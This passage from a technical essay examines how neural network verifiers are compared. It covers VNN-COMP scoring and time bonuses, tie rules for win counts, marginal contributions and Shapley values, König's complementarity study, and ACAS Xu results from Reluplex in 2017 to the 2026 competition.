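A tool's score also depends on how other tools perform. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 vision transformer instances in 2025 and scored 100. In 2026 it proved 123 and scored 61.5, because ACT had entered and received credit for all 200. A new entrant can also change the order of the other tools. Suppose tool C solves 10 instances of one benchmark and 5 of another, and tool D solves 8 and 6. C's total is 100 + 83.3 = 183.3, and D's is 80 + 100 = 180. If a third tool enters and solves 20 instances of the first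 benchmark and none of the second, C's total drops to 50 + 83.3 = 133.3 and D's to 40 + 100 = 140. D then ranks above C, although both solve the same instances as before. Dividing by the number of instances instead of the best tool's points would prevent this, but then a benchmark on which every tool solves only a small fraction of the instances would hardly affect the ranking.

The overall score depends on how many benchmarks a tool enters as well as how well it does on them, because a tool gets 0 on every benchmark it skips. Bright came seventh in 2026 with 1,000.5 points, all from the 11 benchmarks it entered. PyRAT came third overall but scored 995.4 on those same 11. This comparison favors Bright, whose developers picked benchmarks that suited it, but it is the relevant one for a user whose networks Bright supports. Totals from different years are not comparable either. PyRAT's total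 rose from 1,228.4 in 2025 to 1,813.6 in 2026, but the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and PyRAT's average per benchmark fell from 76.8 to 75.6.

### What a gap of one to three instances is worth

For someone who needs only these 186 ACAS Xu problems solved, there is no sampling error because the list is complete. The remaining uncertainty is whether the tools would get the same results again. Between 2025 and 2026, PyRAT went from 185 solved to 186 and CORA from 183 to 184, while NeuralSAT and nnenum both fell from 186 to 183. NeuralSAT and nnenum had each led PyRAT by one problem and CORA by three, but in 2026 they trailed PyRAT by three and CORA by one. nnenum also gave a wrong answer, which lowered its score to 90.3. Some tools, machines and rules for checking counterexamples had changed between the two years, so these shifts do not measure chance variation alone.

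NeuralSAT missed three violations in 2026 that it had found in 2025, although its listed code version and machine type had not changed. In 2025 it took about 108 seconds to find one of them and 92 to find another, excluding startup, with a limit of 116 seconds. Searches this close to the limit can time out on a slightly slower machine or with a less favorable random start, which may explain the change. Repeating each run five or ten times would show how often such timeouts occur.

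Most readers want to know which tool would do better on similar problems. For that question, the instances are a sample, and a paired test is the natural choice because both tools face the same ones. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the instances that exactly one tool solved. If the tools were equally good, each of these instances would be equally likely to have been solved by either tool. When one tool solves three instances that the other misses, and the other solves none that the first misses, the chance of a split at least that lopsided is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. This is the strongest evidence that a gap of three can provide, and a split of 10 to 7 would be weaker evidence. Even when the other tool has no such wins, a tool needs at least six to get below the customary 5%.

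Even this test assumes that instances are independent, which the ACAS Xu instances are not. The 45 networks have the same shape and approximate parts of the same lookup table, and each of the first four properties is checked on all of them. A tool that can handle a property on one network can probably handle it on another. The 2025 results for individual instances have no property labels, but their order and the pattern of answers match properties 1 to 10 in sequence. If that match is correct, NNV's 110 solved instances break down as follows.

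| Property | Solved by NNV, 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 45 | 0% |
| 2 | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| 3 | 36 of 45 | 80% |
| 4 | 41 of 45 | 91% |
| 5 to 10 | 1 of 6 | 17% |

If the 186 instances were independent, the standard error of NNV's solved rate would be the square root of R(1 − R)/N, or 3.6 percentage points. If the four large properties are instead a sample of the properties someone might want to check, the spread of their solved rates gives a standard error of about 21 points. The following year NNV solved 67 more instances, 44 of them from property 1. A paired test would count those 44 as separate successes, but they may well reflect a single improvement to the program or its settings.

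Resampling can take this grouping into account. To estimate how two tools would compare on other networks trained for the same task, a tester draws 45 networks at random from the 45, allowing repeats, and includes every instance of each network drawn. The tester then computes the difference between the tools' solved rates, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the differences. To estimate how the tools would compare on new properties, the tester draws properties instead of networks. But there are only ten properties, and four of them account for 180 of the 186 instances, so this range is likely to be too rough to use, and it's better to publish the counts for each property.

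Resampling can't estimate the uncertainty of a perfect result. A tool that solved all 186 instances solves all of them in every draw, so the range is just 100%. By a common rule of thumb, N independent trials without a failure are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as about 3/N, which is 1.6% for 186 instances. The uncertainty is larger here because the ACAS Xu instances are related.

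## Counting wins: which verifier was fastest, and how often

Two verifiers with the same solved rate may be fast on different instances, and counting wins is a simple way to look for this. A verifier wins an instance when it gives a correct answer faster than all the others compared. Win counts are easy to misread because they depend on how ties are counted, on startup times and on which other verifiers were included.

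### Rules for awarding a win

Only correct answers can count as wins, because otherwise a program that immediately printed "proved" would be the fastest on every instance. If every tool times out, no tool wins, and if only one tool solves the instance, it wins even if it needed almost the whole time limit. A win can therefore mean that a tool was half a second faster than the others or that no other tool found an answer. A table is more useful if it counts these two cases separately.

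A verifier can also win by guessing correctly. CGDTest, a 2022 entrant that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, received credit for 115 answers on ACAS Xu and was fastest or tied for fastest on all of them. Of these answers, 85 were "proved", an answer that a search for counterexamples can only guess. Another seven of its answers were wrong.

Run times vary a little from run to run, so a tiny lead should count as a tie. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the first version of their comparison, awarded no win if the two fastest times differed by less than 1%. VNN-COMP treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal and gave every tied tool a win. The two thresholds are the same at 20 seconds. At half a second, 1% is only 5 milliseconds, which is probably less than the random variation. At an hour, 0.2 seconds is far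 too small a margin. A tester can avoid these problems by requiring a lead that exceeds both a fixed time and a percentage, and can choose the two values by repeating some runs.

Ties can also form chains. With times of 5.0, 5.15 and 5.3 seconds, each tool is within 0.2 seconds of the next, but the slowest is 0.3 seconds behind the fastest. If every time is compared with the fastest one, only the first two tools tie.

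Several tools can share a win on the same instance, so the total number of wins can be far higher than the number of instances. In 2021, the tools had a total of 759 wins on the 186 ACAS Xu instances, or about four per instance.

### An example with three different leaders

Three invented verifiers, E, F and G, run on six instances with a time limit of 100 seconds. The last row gives PAR-2, a penalised average that counts each failure as twice the time limit.

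| Instance | E | F | G | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 5 s | 60 s | E |
| 2 | 3 s | 8 s | 70 s | E |
| 3 | 4 s | 9 s | 75 s | E |
| 4 | 30 s | 12 s | 80 s | F |
| 5 | timeout | 16 s | 85 s | F |
| 6 | timeout | timeout | 95 s | G |
| Wins | **3** | 2 | 1 | |
| Solved rate | 67% | 83% | **100%** | |
| Penalised average | 73.2 s | **41.7 s** | 77.5 s | |

E has the most wins, G the highest solved rate and F the lowest penalised average. E would suit someone whose instances are mostly easy, but G is the only choice for someone who needs all six answers.

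A tool's solved rate and penalised average depend only on its own runs, but its number of wins also depends on the other tools' runs. If E had not taken part, F would have won five instances instead of two. Now suppose E takes part along with E2, a copy of E with slightly different settings. E2 is a tenth of a second faster than E on instances 1 and 2, a tenth slower on instance 3, and equally fast on the rest, so the new count depends on the tie rule.

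| Rule | E | E2 | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without E2 | 3 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Any lead wins | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Within 0.2 s is a tie, and all tied tools win | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Within 0.2 s is a tie, and nobody wins | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

E goes from first place to last under the final rule, although its times have not changed. Related programs do enter the same comparisons. For example, Debona, which began as a modified copy of VeriNet, competed against it in 2021 and 2022.

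Startup time can have just as large an effect. Suppose the times in the first table exclude startup, which takes 7 seconds for E and 1 second for F and G. With startup included, E needs 9, 10 and 11 seconds on the first three instances, and F needs 6, 9 and 10. F now has five wins and E has none. The solved rates stay the same, and no penalised average rises by more than 5 seconds.

ERAN's overall score in VNN-COMP 2021 depended on how its startup overhead was subtracted. The overhead was 3.7 seconds on the CPU and 7.1 seconds on the GPU. Subtracting 3.7 seconds on every benchmark gave ERAN 581.1 points, just behind OVAL's 582.0. Subtracting the overhead for the mode used on each benchmark gave ERAN 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. The organisers awarded both tools third place. ERAN's bonuses for being fastest on the benchmarks where it used the GPU were worth about 60 points, so they could account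 for nearly all of the increase in its score.

### Win counts in the first version of Bunel and colleagues' study

The November 2017 version compared Reluplex, Planet, a mixed-integer encoding (MIP) and the group's own branch-and-bound method (BaB), which splits the input region. The solved counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | ACAS Xu: solved of 188 | Wins | CollisionDetection: solved of 500 | Wins | TwinStream: solved of 81 | Wins |
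|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | 157 | 147 | 500 | 0 | 23 | 4 |
| Reluplex | 150 | 9 | 497 | 100 | 43 | 1 |
| MIP | 93 | 5 | 500 | 28 | 53 | 41 |
| Planet | 87 | 1 | 500 | 354 | 51 | 13 |

On ACAS Xu, BaB solved only seven more properties than Reluplex, so their solved rates were almost equal, but BaB was fastest sixteen times as often. No method solved 26 of the properties, and each of the other 162 had a single fastest method. BaB solved 157 of the 162 and was fastest on all but ten of those 157.

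CollisionDetection shows the opposite pattern. BaB solved all 500 properties but was never the fastest. It took about 5 seconds on average to find a counterexample and 29 seconds to complete a proof, while Planet averaged half a second or less on both. With a two-hour limit, these differences did not affect the solved rate, and they would hardly matter to someone checking ten properties. The gap between Planet and MIP on proofs, 0.18 seconds against 0.65, is small enough that it may come from the time needed to start Python and Gurobi.

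### VNN-COMP's time bonus, 2021 to 2022

In the 2020 competition, participants ran their own tools and reported the results, so there was no common basis for rewarding speed. In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves and introduced a time bonus. The fastest tool on each solved instance received 2 points and the second fastest received 1, on top of the 10 for a correct answer. After subtracting startup overhead, the organisers counted any time below 1 second as 1 second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as ties.

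Five first places were thus worth as much as one more solved instance. However, a violation that random testing or a simple attack could also find earned only 1 point in 2021, so on those instances being fastest earned twice as many points as the correct answer itself.

The bonus decided the order of the leading tools on ACAS Xu that year. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each proved 138 properties and found 47 violations. Without the bonus, all four would have tied at 1,598 points. They were fastest or tied for fastest on 155, 117, 98 and 67 instances respectively, so their scores ranged from 100 for nnenum to 90.7 for α,β-CROWN. NNV was fastest on every instance it solved, but it solved only 29.

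The 2022 edition kept the same bonus. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* reports that MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN tied at 435 points on an image benchmark called sri-resnet-b. MN-BaB solved 38 instances and was the fastest on 24, while α,β-CROWN solved 39 and was the fastest on 9. MN-BaB earned 10 more points for speed, which offset the 10 points α,β-CROWN earned for solving one more instance.

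On very easy problems, the bonus hardly separated the tools. A benchmark of small reinforcement-learning controllers had 296 solved instances and 1,993 wins, or nearly seven wins per solved instance. Most of the tools probably finished within the 1-second minimum.

VNN-COMP dropped the time bonus in 2023, the same year it raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150. Brix and colleagues state in the 2023 rules that, "as opposed to previous years", there was no bonus. The reports for 2024 and 2025 repeat the phrase, so someone who reads only those could date the change too late. There was still no bonus in 2026.

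Results tables from editions without a bonus may still have a column headed "Fastest". A 0 for every tool in that column means the scoring program awarded no bonuses, and doesn't show which tool was fastest. Anyone who wants win counts for these years has to compute them from the times on individual instances, after choosing a tie rule and subtracting each tool's startup overhead where the times include it.

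### Measuring what each tool adds

Wins spread over several tools suggest that a user might do better with more than one. The *virtual best solver*, an imaginary program that always matches the fastest tool on each instance, measures how much better. In the example with E, F and G, it solves all six instances in 2, 3, 4, 12, 16 and 95 seconds, an average of 22 seconds, compared with the best single tool's penalised average of 41.7 seconds.

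A user could count on reaching that figure only by predicting perfectly which tool to run, or by having enough hardware to run all three at once. A user with one machine could split the 100 seconds equally between the tools, but G would then have only 33 seconds and solve nothing.

To measure what a tool adds to a group, let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the group V solves. The *marginal contribution* of a tool v is the number of instances the group would lose without it:

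MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

In the example, G has a marginal contribution of 1, because only G solves instance 6. E and F each have 0, because G solves every instance they solve. This measure counts only solved instances, so it leaves out the time E saves. Without E, the virtual best solver would take 145 seconds in total instead of 132.

Marginal contribution can undervalue similar tools. If G had an exact copy, neither would add anything to a group that already contained the other. Both would therefore score 0, even though a user who dropped both would lose an instance.

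The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose we add the tools to a group one at a time and credit each with the instances that no earlier tool had solved. A tool's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for three tools.

| Order of joining | Credit to E | Credit to F | Credit to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, G | 4 | 1 | 1 |
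| E, G, F | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| F, E, G | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| F, G, E | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| G, E, F | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| G, F, E | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 |

The values add up to 6, the number of instances the group solves. Calculating them doesn't require listing the orders. The credit for an instance goes to whichever of its solvers joins first, and each solver is equally likely to join first. So if nᵢ tools solve instance i, each of them receives 1/nᵢ for it. E solves four instances, all of which the other two tools also solve, so its value is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33.

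Adding the near-copy E2 lowers E's Shapley value from 1.33 to 1, so the Shapley value also depends on which other tools are compared, but it changes less abruptly than a count of wins. Two tools that solve exactly the same instances have equal Shapley values, so high and similar values do not show that the tools complement each other.

### A study of how verifiers complement each other

In the thesis chapter "Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification", König applied these measures to the one-hour tests of eight verifiers described earlier. The tests used 100 images for each of 41 digit networks and 38 photograph networks. Each test checked whether the predicted label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.012. König then repeated the tests with eight other limits between 0.004 and 0.04. The experiments used about 16 years of processor time and one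 year of GPU time.

König does not list how many instances each pair of GPU tools had in common, but these numbers can be calculated from the published totals and marginal contributions. The data cover 2,500 instances on ReLU networks for each type of image.

| Solved by | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BaDNB only | 8 | 250 |
| α,β-CROWN only | 0 | 7 |
| MN-BaB only | 18 | 20 |
| BaDNB and α,β-CROWN | 197 | 468 |
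| BaDNB and MN-BaB | 35 | 266 |
| α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB | 1,102 | 5 |
| All three | 948 | 1,348 |
| At least one | 2,308 | 2,364 |

(For photographs, König gives 1,048 instances solved by all three, but only 1,348 fits the other totals and the Shapley values.)

On digits, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances and had the highest Shapley value, 966, but its marginal contribution was 0 because each instance it solved was also solved by BaDNB or MN-BaB. MN-BaB solved 53 instances that α,β-CROWN did not, and α,β-CROWN solved 197 that MN-BaB did not.

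These differences are weaker evidence about the algorithms than they seem. On digits, BaDNB failed on 1,312 instances, all of them because of software errors or unsupported networks. α,β-CROWN had 251 such errors and only two timeouts, so at least 51 of the 53 instances that MN-BaB solved and α,β-CROWN did not must have been errors. These failures matter to someone choosing a tool today, but fixing the software could remove most of their effect.

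The CPU tools give better evidence of differences in search. On digits, nearly all of VeriNet's failures were timeouts, while most of nnenum's came from running out of memory. When König raised the memory limit from 3 GB to 30 GB, most of those memory failures became timeouts. Each tool still solved instances that the other did not.

Among the five CPU tools, VeriNet solved the most digit instances (1,799) but had the lowest marginal contribution, with only 16 that none of the other four solved. The branch-and-bound tool BaBSB solved the fewest (358) and had a marginal contribution of 23. Together the five tools solved 1,913 instances, of which only 103 depended on a single tool. König mostly reports each tool's contribution as a share of these 103, which makes the effect look large. Neurify's share was the highest at 25%, or 26 instances.

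Neurify's contribution was much larger on photographs, at 119 of 972 instances. With half an hour each, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 instances, or 99% of what all five tools could solve. Running alone for an hour, they solved 915 and 841 respectively.

These results also depend on how much the pixels may change. Testing only at a limit of 0.012 would have made Marabou look dispensable on digits. It contributed 20 instances at that limit but 784 across all nine limits, because it did comparatively well when larger changes were allowed.

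König also compared CPU and GPU tools at equal cost. The GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour, so König cut the GPU tools' time from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved all but two of the 2,247 digit instances it had solved before. Even so, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of all eight tools on digits when König combined the nine limits. MN-BaB accounted for 28% of the unique solutions on photographs at the 0.012 limit, but none of these were proofs, so they would not help a user who only needs proofs.

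### The same analysis of VNN-COMP 2022

König also applied the measures to the 2022 competition results and found much less variety among the GPU tools. α,β-CROWN dominated, while MN-BaB and VeriNet, which ran on a GPU that year, had marginal contributions of 0 in every category. König attributes the contrast to the competition's smaller range of networks, with 17 for this type of problem compared with 79 in König's own tests. Tuning may also play a part, since entrants make sure their tools can read the benchmarks, which removes many of the errors that separated the tools in König's tests.

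α,β-CROWN has one small weakness that the zero marginal contributions don't show. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images, it found no counterexamples, while MN-BaB and VeriNet each found three. Those two tools must have found the same three, because neither had a marginal contribution.

On fully connected networks, the CPU tools nnenum and PeregriNN solved 411 and 397 instances. König reports that each solved many instances that the other missed, but gives no count. The competition's results for separate benchmarks give minimum counts. nnenum solved 21 more digit instances than PeregriNN and 4 more in a benchmark on probability densities, while PeregriNN solved 9 more on TLLVerifyBench and 2 more on the reinforcement-learning controllers. So nnenum solved at least 25 instances that PeregriNN missed, and PeregriNN at least 11 that nnenum missed. Since all the CPU tools together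 solved about 434, the true numbers cannot be much above 37 and 23. The tools complement each other, but they agree on well over 80% of the instances.

In another category, which combined image segmentation with database indexing, the same two tools had Shapley values of 46% and 50% of the total. They barely complemented each other here, since nnenum solved 23 of the 24 instances that PeregriNN solved.

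Wrong answers can also distort measures of unique contributions, because a false proof that no other tool reproduces counts as a unique contribution. König excluded CGDTest partly for this reason. However, König's counts for VeraPak add up to 122, which matches the 117 correct and five wrong answers recorded by the competition, so the analysis seems to include the errors. For Marabou, König counts 122 solved instances on convolutional networks, but the competition's scored tables show only 46. König's finding that Marabou solved 36 of these instances that no other tool could solve, even on a GPU, therefore needs checking against the original logs.

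## What the ACAS Xu comparisons found, from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to answer 166 ACAS Xu instances, and it left five others unanswered. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 instances of the competition's version, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Better methods, faster hardware and nine years of practice on the same problems could all have contributed, and some comparisons from the years between help separate their effects.

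### Reluplex in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on two of the 45 networks. They used eight simple problems, each to determine whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and allowed four hours per problem. The general-purpose solvers were CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula, and the optimiser Gurobi. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the problems, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi solved three, each in about a second. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each and the other in 93 seconds.

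Gurobi's logs showed that it was quick when it could avoid splitting a problem into cases and timed out when it could not. This supported Reluplex's approach of splitting on a unit only when repairs keep failing. But the test was small and every query was satisfiable, so it did not measure how the solvers compared at proving queries unsatisfiable.

Reluplex then ran alone on the ten properties. On average, property 4 took about 5 minutes per network, and property 1 took 2.7 hours on the 41 networks where Reluplex finished. Property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Reluplex timed out five times, once on property 7 and on four networks for property 1. On the 41 networks it finished for property 1, it split about 37,000 times per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of unit states for a network with 300 units.

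### The first test of verifiers against each other

Bunel and colleagues describe their November 2017 study as the first experimental comparison of published tools. Their method, BaB, solved only seven more properties than Reluplex, but the two methods' average times differed much more.

| Method | Average, violated properties | Average, true properties | Average over the properties it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
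| BaB | 128 s | 734 s | 393 s |
| Reluplex | 2,078 s | 1,868 s | 1,491 s |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 6,014 s | 2,708 s | 620 s |
| Planet | 7,200 s | 2,533 s | 387 s |

The first two columns count each timeout as 7,200 seconds and leave out the 26 properties that no method solved. The last column is calculated from those two columns and the solved counts. Planet has the lowest figure in the last column because it solved only 87 properties, presumably the easier ones.

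BaB was 16 times as fast as Reluplex on violated properties but only 2.5 times as fast on true ones. Together, the methods found 35 violations. BaB must have found all of them, because one timeout would have added 206 seconds to its average time on violated properties. Planet's average time on these properties equals the time limit, so it found no violations.

Bunel and colleagues suggest that BaB did well on violated properties because the networks have only five inputs. BaB tests random points in each piece of the input region, and with so few inputs the points soon cover it well. Planet assigns states, active or inactive, one unit at a time. It reports a counterexample only when it has a consistent assignment for all the units, and it has no rule for trying promising assignments first. With 300 units, finding a counterexample can take a very long time.

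In the same comparison, Reluplex returned false proofs for three CollisionDetection properties, which its developers traced to numerical instability, and invalid counterexamples for 17 of the TwinStream properties. The extended version of the study reports no errors on ACAS Xu.

### BaBSB and the 2018 results

For the 2018 conference version, Bunel and colleagues added BaBSB, a variant of BaB with a better rule for choosing splits. They compared seven methods on ACAS Xu: Reluplex, Planet, BlackBox (Gurobi with a direct encoding), MIPplanet (a mixed-integer encoding that uses Planet's bounds), and three branch-and-bound methods of their own, BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB (which splits on ReLU units).

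Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 79.26% of the properties in two hours. BaBSB solved 98.40% (185 of 188) in one hour. It matched Reluplex's rate in about a hundredth of the time, or about 72 seconds, so on one processor core it was already solving about four-fifths of the properties within the limit that the competition would later set.

To run any of these methods, Bunel and colleagues first turn the property into a question about the sign of one number. Property 10, for example, requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest of the five scores. They add layers to the network that compute

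m = min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR) − y_COC,

and the property holds if the smallest possible value of m is positive. Reluplex's developers had instead run four separate searches, one for each turn that might score lower than "clear of conflict".

BaBSB then repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the piece of the input region whose lower bound on m is smallest.
2. For each of the five inputs, it considers cutting the piece in half along that input and computes a rough lower bound on m for both halves. The formula, by Wong and Kolter, needs only one backward pass through the network.
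3. It makes the cut for which the worse half has the highest bound.
4. On each new half, it recomputes the lower and upper bounds of the hidden units by linear programming, builds Planet's relaxation from them, and minimises m over that relaxation.
5. It discards a half if the result is positive. It also tests random points, and stops with a counterexample if m is negative at any of them.

The fourth step can require 600 linear programs for each half, one for each of the two bounds on 300 units. BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per subproblem, or about 3 milliseconds per linear program.

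### Why fewer, slower subproblems won

Each method differs from the next in one main respect, so the comparison works as an *ablation*, a test of what each component contributes.

reluBaB differs from Planet mainly in recomputing the hidden units' bounds for every subproblem, and it solved far more properties. The toy network from the first section, with s = x₁ + x₂, shows why this helps. On the whole square, the relaxation gives y ≥ −4. Now take the quarter where x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 0. There s lies between −2 and 2, but the inequalities for the whole square still add up to a + b ≤ 4. Recomputing them for the quarter gives a ≤ (s + 2)/2 and b ≤ (2 − s)/2. These add up to 2, so y ≥ −2, which is the exact minimum. In a deep network, a tighter bound in one layer also tightens those in later layers, and Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing helped more on an ACAS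 Xu network than on the shallower CollisionDetection one.

reluBaB and BaB differ mainly in where they split. Their results on ACAS Xu were close, so splitting the inputs instead of the units contributed little by itself.

BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose the input to cut. BaB cuts the longest edge of the piece, even if the network's output hardly depends on that input. Each such cut doubles the number of pieces but barely tightens the bounds. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. There were 26 properties that no method had solved in the first version of the study, and BaBSB left three unsolved.

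The table shows what each method spent on a subproblem, and how many it could examine in two hours at that rate.

| Method | How it splits | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | Input chosen by rough bounds | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB | Longest input edge | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| reluBaB | First undecided ReLU unit | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | ReLU unit it has repaired most often | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
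| MIPplanet | Gurobi's own rule | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | ReLU unit, without a priority rule | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

Planet spends less time on each subproblem than BaBSB, but this allows only about ten more rounds of splitting, if every round doubles the number of subproblems. The 185 properties that BaBSB solved each took roughly 2,000 subproblems or fewer, assuming that its average time per subproblem on the 20 properties holds for the rest.

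Reluplex falls between these extremes in computation, but its relaxation is looser than Planet's. It caps a unit's output at the unit's upper bound u, whatever the input. In the toy network, this gives only y ≥ −8, the same bound as interval arithmetic, so Reluplex would have to split, while Planet's relaxation completes the proof without splitting.

The ablation's main weakness is that Reluplex and Planet used the GLPK solver library while the other methods used Gurobi. This does not affect the comparisons between BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB, so the effect of the splitting rule is well established, but the size of the gap to Reluplex is less certain.

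### The reviewers' objections and the journal version

One of the three reviewers of the conference paper by Bunel and colleagues was disturbed that Gurobi had returned invalid counterexamples on about 12% of the CollisionDetection problems. The reviewer called this error rate "unheard of" and wondered whether it affected other findings. The reviewer guessed that these "counterexamples" had an output of exactly zero and suggested searching for slightly negative outputs instead. The tests of the mixed-integer variants largely confirm the guess. The problem did not appear on ACAS Xu, so it does not change the paper's main result.

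The same reviewer thought the novelty was limited, because branch and bound is standard in optimisation, and questioned whether Reluplex belongs in that framework. Reluplex's repairs of violated constraints resemble local search, and the journal version describes them as a heuristic search for a counterexample inside each subproblem. This reading is reasonable, because Reluplex splits when repairs fail and discards subproblems that its relaxation rules out.

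A second reviewer wanted many more splitting rules and pointed to SCIP, an optimisation program that includes many. This objection matters more for the ACAS Xu results, because the ablation shows that BaBSB's rule is far better than cutting the longest edge, but that is a very simple baseline. The third reviewer praised the speedup and asked for larger networks.

In response to requests for larger networks and more splitting rules, the 2020 journal version adds convolutional networks for digit images and BaBSR, which splits on ReLU units. BaBSR scores each undecided unit by estimating how far splitting on it would raise the lower bound, and it computes all the scores in one backward pass through the network. It also replaces the hundreds of linear programs per subproblem with quickly computed bounds on the hidden units and a single linear program for the output. A variant, BaBSRL, uses linear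 programming for the bounds of one more layer. The journal version also adds two outside tools, ERAN and Neurify.

None of this changed the ACAS Xu results, because Bunel and colleagues left BaBSR and BaBSRL out of the tests on small networks, where they considered the tightest bounds practical to compute, and ran ERAN and Neurify only on the digit networks. The article also describes ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits inputs according to their estimated influence on the output, but does not test it. BaBSB's advantage on ACAS Xu is therefore over the methods of 2017, and the study does not show whether BaBSB's splitting rule is better than ReluVal's.

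### The competition record

The next table covers 2021, the first VNN-COMP with common hardware, and the two most recent editions. NNV took part in all three.

| Year | Limit | Instances | Tools that solved all | Best rate | NNV's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116 s | 186 | None | 99.5% | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 116 s | 186 | nnenum, NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN | 100% | 59.1% |
| 2026 | 116 s | 186 | Vibecheck, PyRAT, α,β-CROWN | 100% | 95.2% |

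In 2021, four tools tied for the best rate, each one proof short of a perfect result. The best verifiers' times had thus fallen from hours to two minutes, and only one instance was left for them to solve in later editions. More of the other tools came close to the best rate after 2021. NNV, for example, had the lowest rate in 2025 but trailed the leaders by only nine instances in 2026.

Ladner and colleagues give these results for 2026. Of the two machines, only g5 has a graphics card.

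| Tool | Machine | Proved | Violated | Penalties | Solved rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | g5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | g5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | g5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| CORA | g5 | 137 | 47 | 0 | 98.9% | 98.9 |
| NeuralSAT | g5 | 139 | 44 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.4 |
| Bright | g5 | 133 | 46 | 0 | 96.2% | 96.2 |
| NNV | g5 | 130 | 47 | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2 |
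| nnenum | m5 | 139 | 44 | 1 | 98.4% | 90.3 |
| SobolBox | m5 | 115 | 42 | 0 | 84.4% | 84.4 |
| ACT | g5 | 132 | 46 | 3 | 95.7% | 71.5 |
| n2v | g5 | 80 | 38 | 0 | 63.4% | 63.4 |
| SuperSimple | m5 | 54 | 38 | 0 | 49.5% | 49.5 |
| Agate | g5 | 85 | 0 | 46 | 45.7% | 0 |

Of the three tools with perfect results in 2025, only α,β-CROWN repeated them. NeuralSAT missed three violations but gave no wrong answers. nnenum received a penalty. Based on the list of running times, the penalty was for the fifth network on property 2, if the instances follow the order of the properties. That network violates the property, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in half a second. nnenum either wrongly reported the property as proved or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the published tables do not show which.

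The penalty was one of 58 that nnenum received in the regular track, 54 of them on safeNLP. Its developers had changed how it handles convolutional layers and added some support for a new type of connection since the previous year, so a 2025 result does not show that the 2026 version is reliable. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties, all on safeNLP and SoundnessBench. Neither tool's ACAS Xu results suggest problems on that scale, which is a good reason not to judge a verifier's reliability on this benchmark alone.

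Agate received 46 penalties because, according to its developer, a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The developer has since fixed the bug. If all 46 were genuine violations, a working version would have solved 131 instances, or 70%.

### How much of the speedup came from better methods

Bunel and colleagues' results are the best evidence that methods account for much of the change. BaBSB and Reluplex solved the same properties on the same processor, using one core each, so hardware cannot explain the hundredfold difference. The choice of Gurobi over GLPK may explain part of it.

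nnenum provides a check that does not depend on Gurobi. It is a Python program that represents the possible values in each layer as polyhedra, starts with rough approximations and refines them where necessary. It uses no graphics card, and it solves linear programs with GLPK, the library on which Reluplex was built. The first 45 instances in the 2026 list appear to be property 1. nnenum proved all of them in a total of about 490 seconds, or 11 seconds per network, with a maximum of 78. Reluplex had averaged about 9,600 seconds on the 41 networks it finished, almost 900 times as long. Even if nnenum had made perfect use of the m5 machine's 64 virtual processors, they would explain a factor of 64 at most. That leaves a factor of about 14, and processor cores have not become 14 times faster since 2017. The true contribution of better methods is probably larger, because programs rarely keep 64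 processors fully busy and the four networks on which Reluplex timed out are missing from its average.

Two weaker tools show that neither fast hardware nor tight bounds is enough on its own. Agate ran on a graphics card and split the input region, but it computed bounds with interval arithmetic, the loosest method. It proved only 3 of those first 45 instances, taking 38 to 97 seconds, while nnenum took under 2 seconds on each of the three. SuperSimple computes much tighter bounds but never splits, and it proved none of the 45. The comparison is rough because Agate was an early version with limited engineering, but it agrees with the 2018 ablation, in which the large gains came from combining good bounds with splitting.

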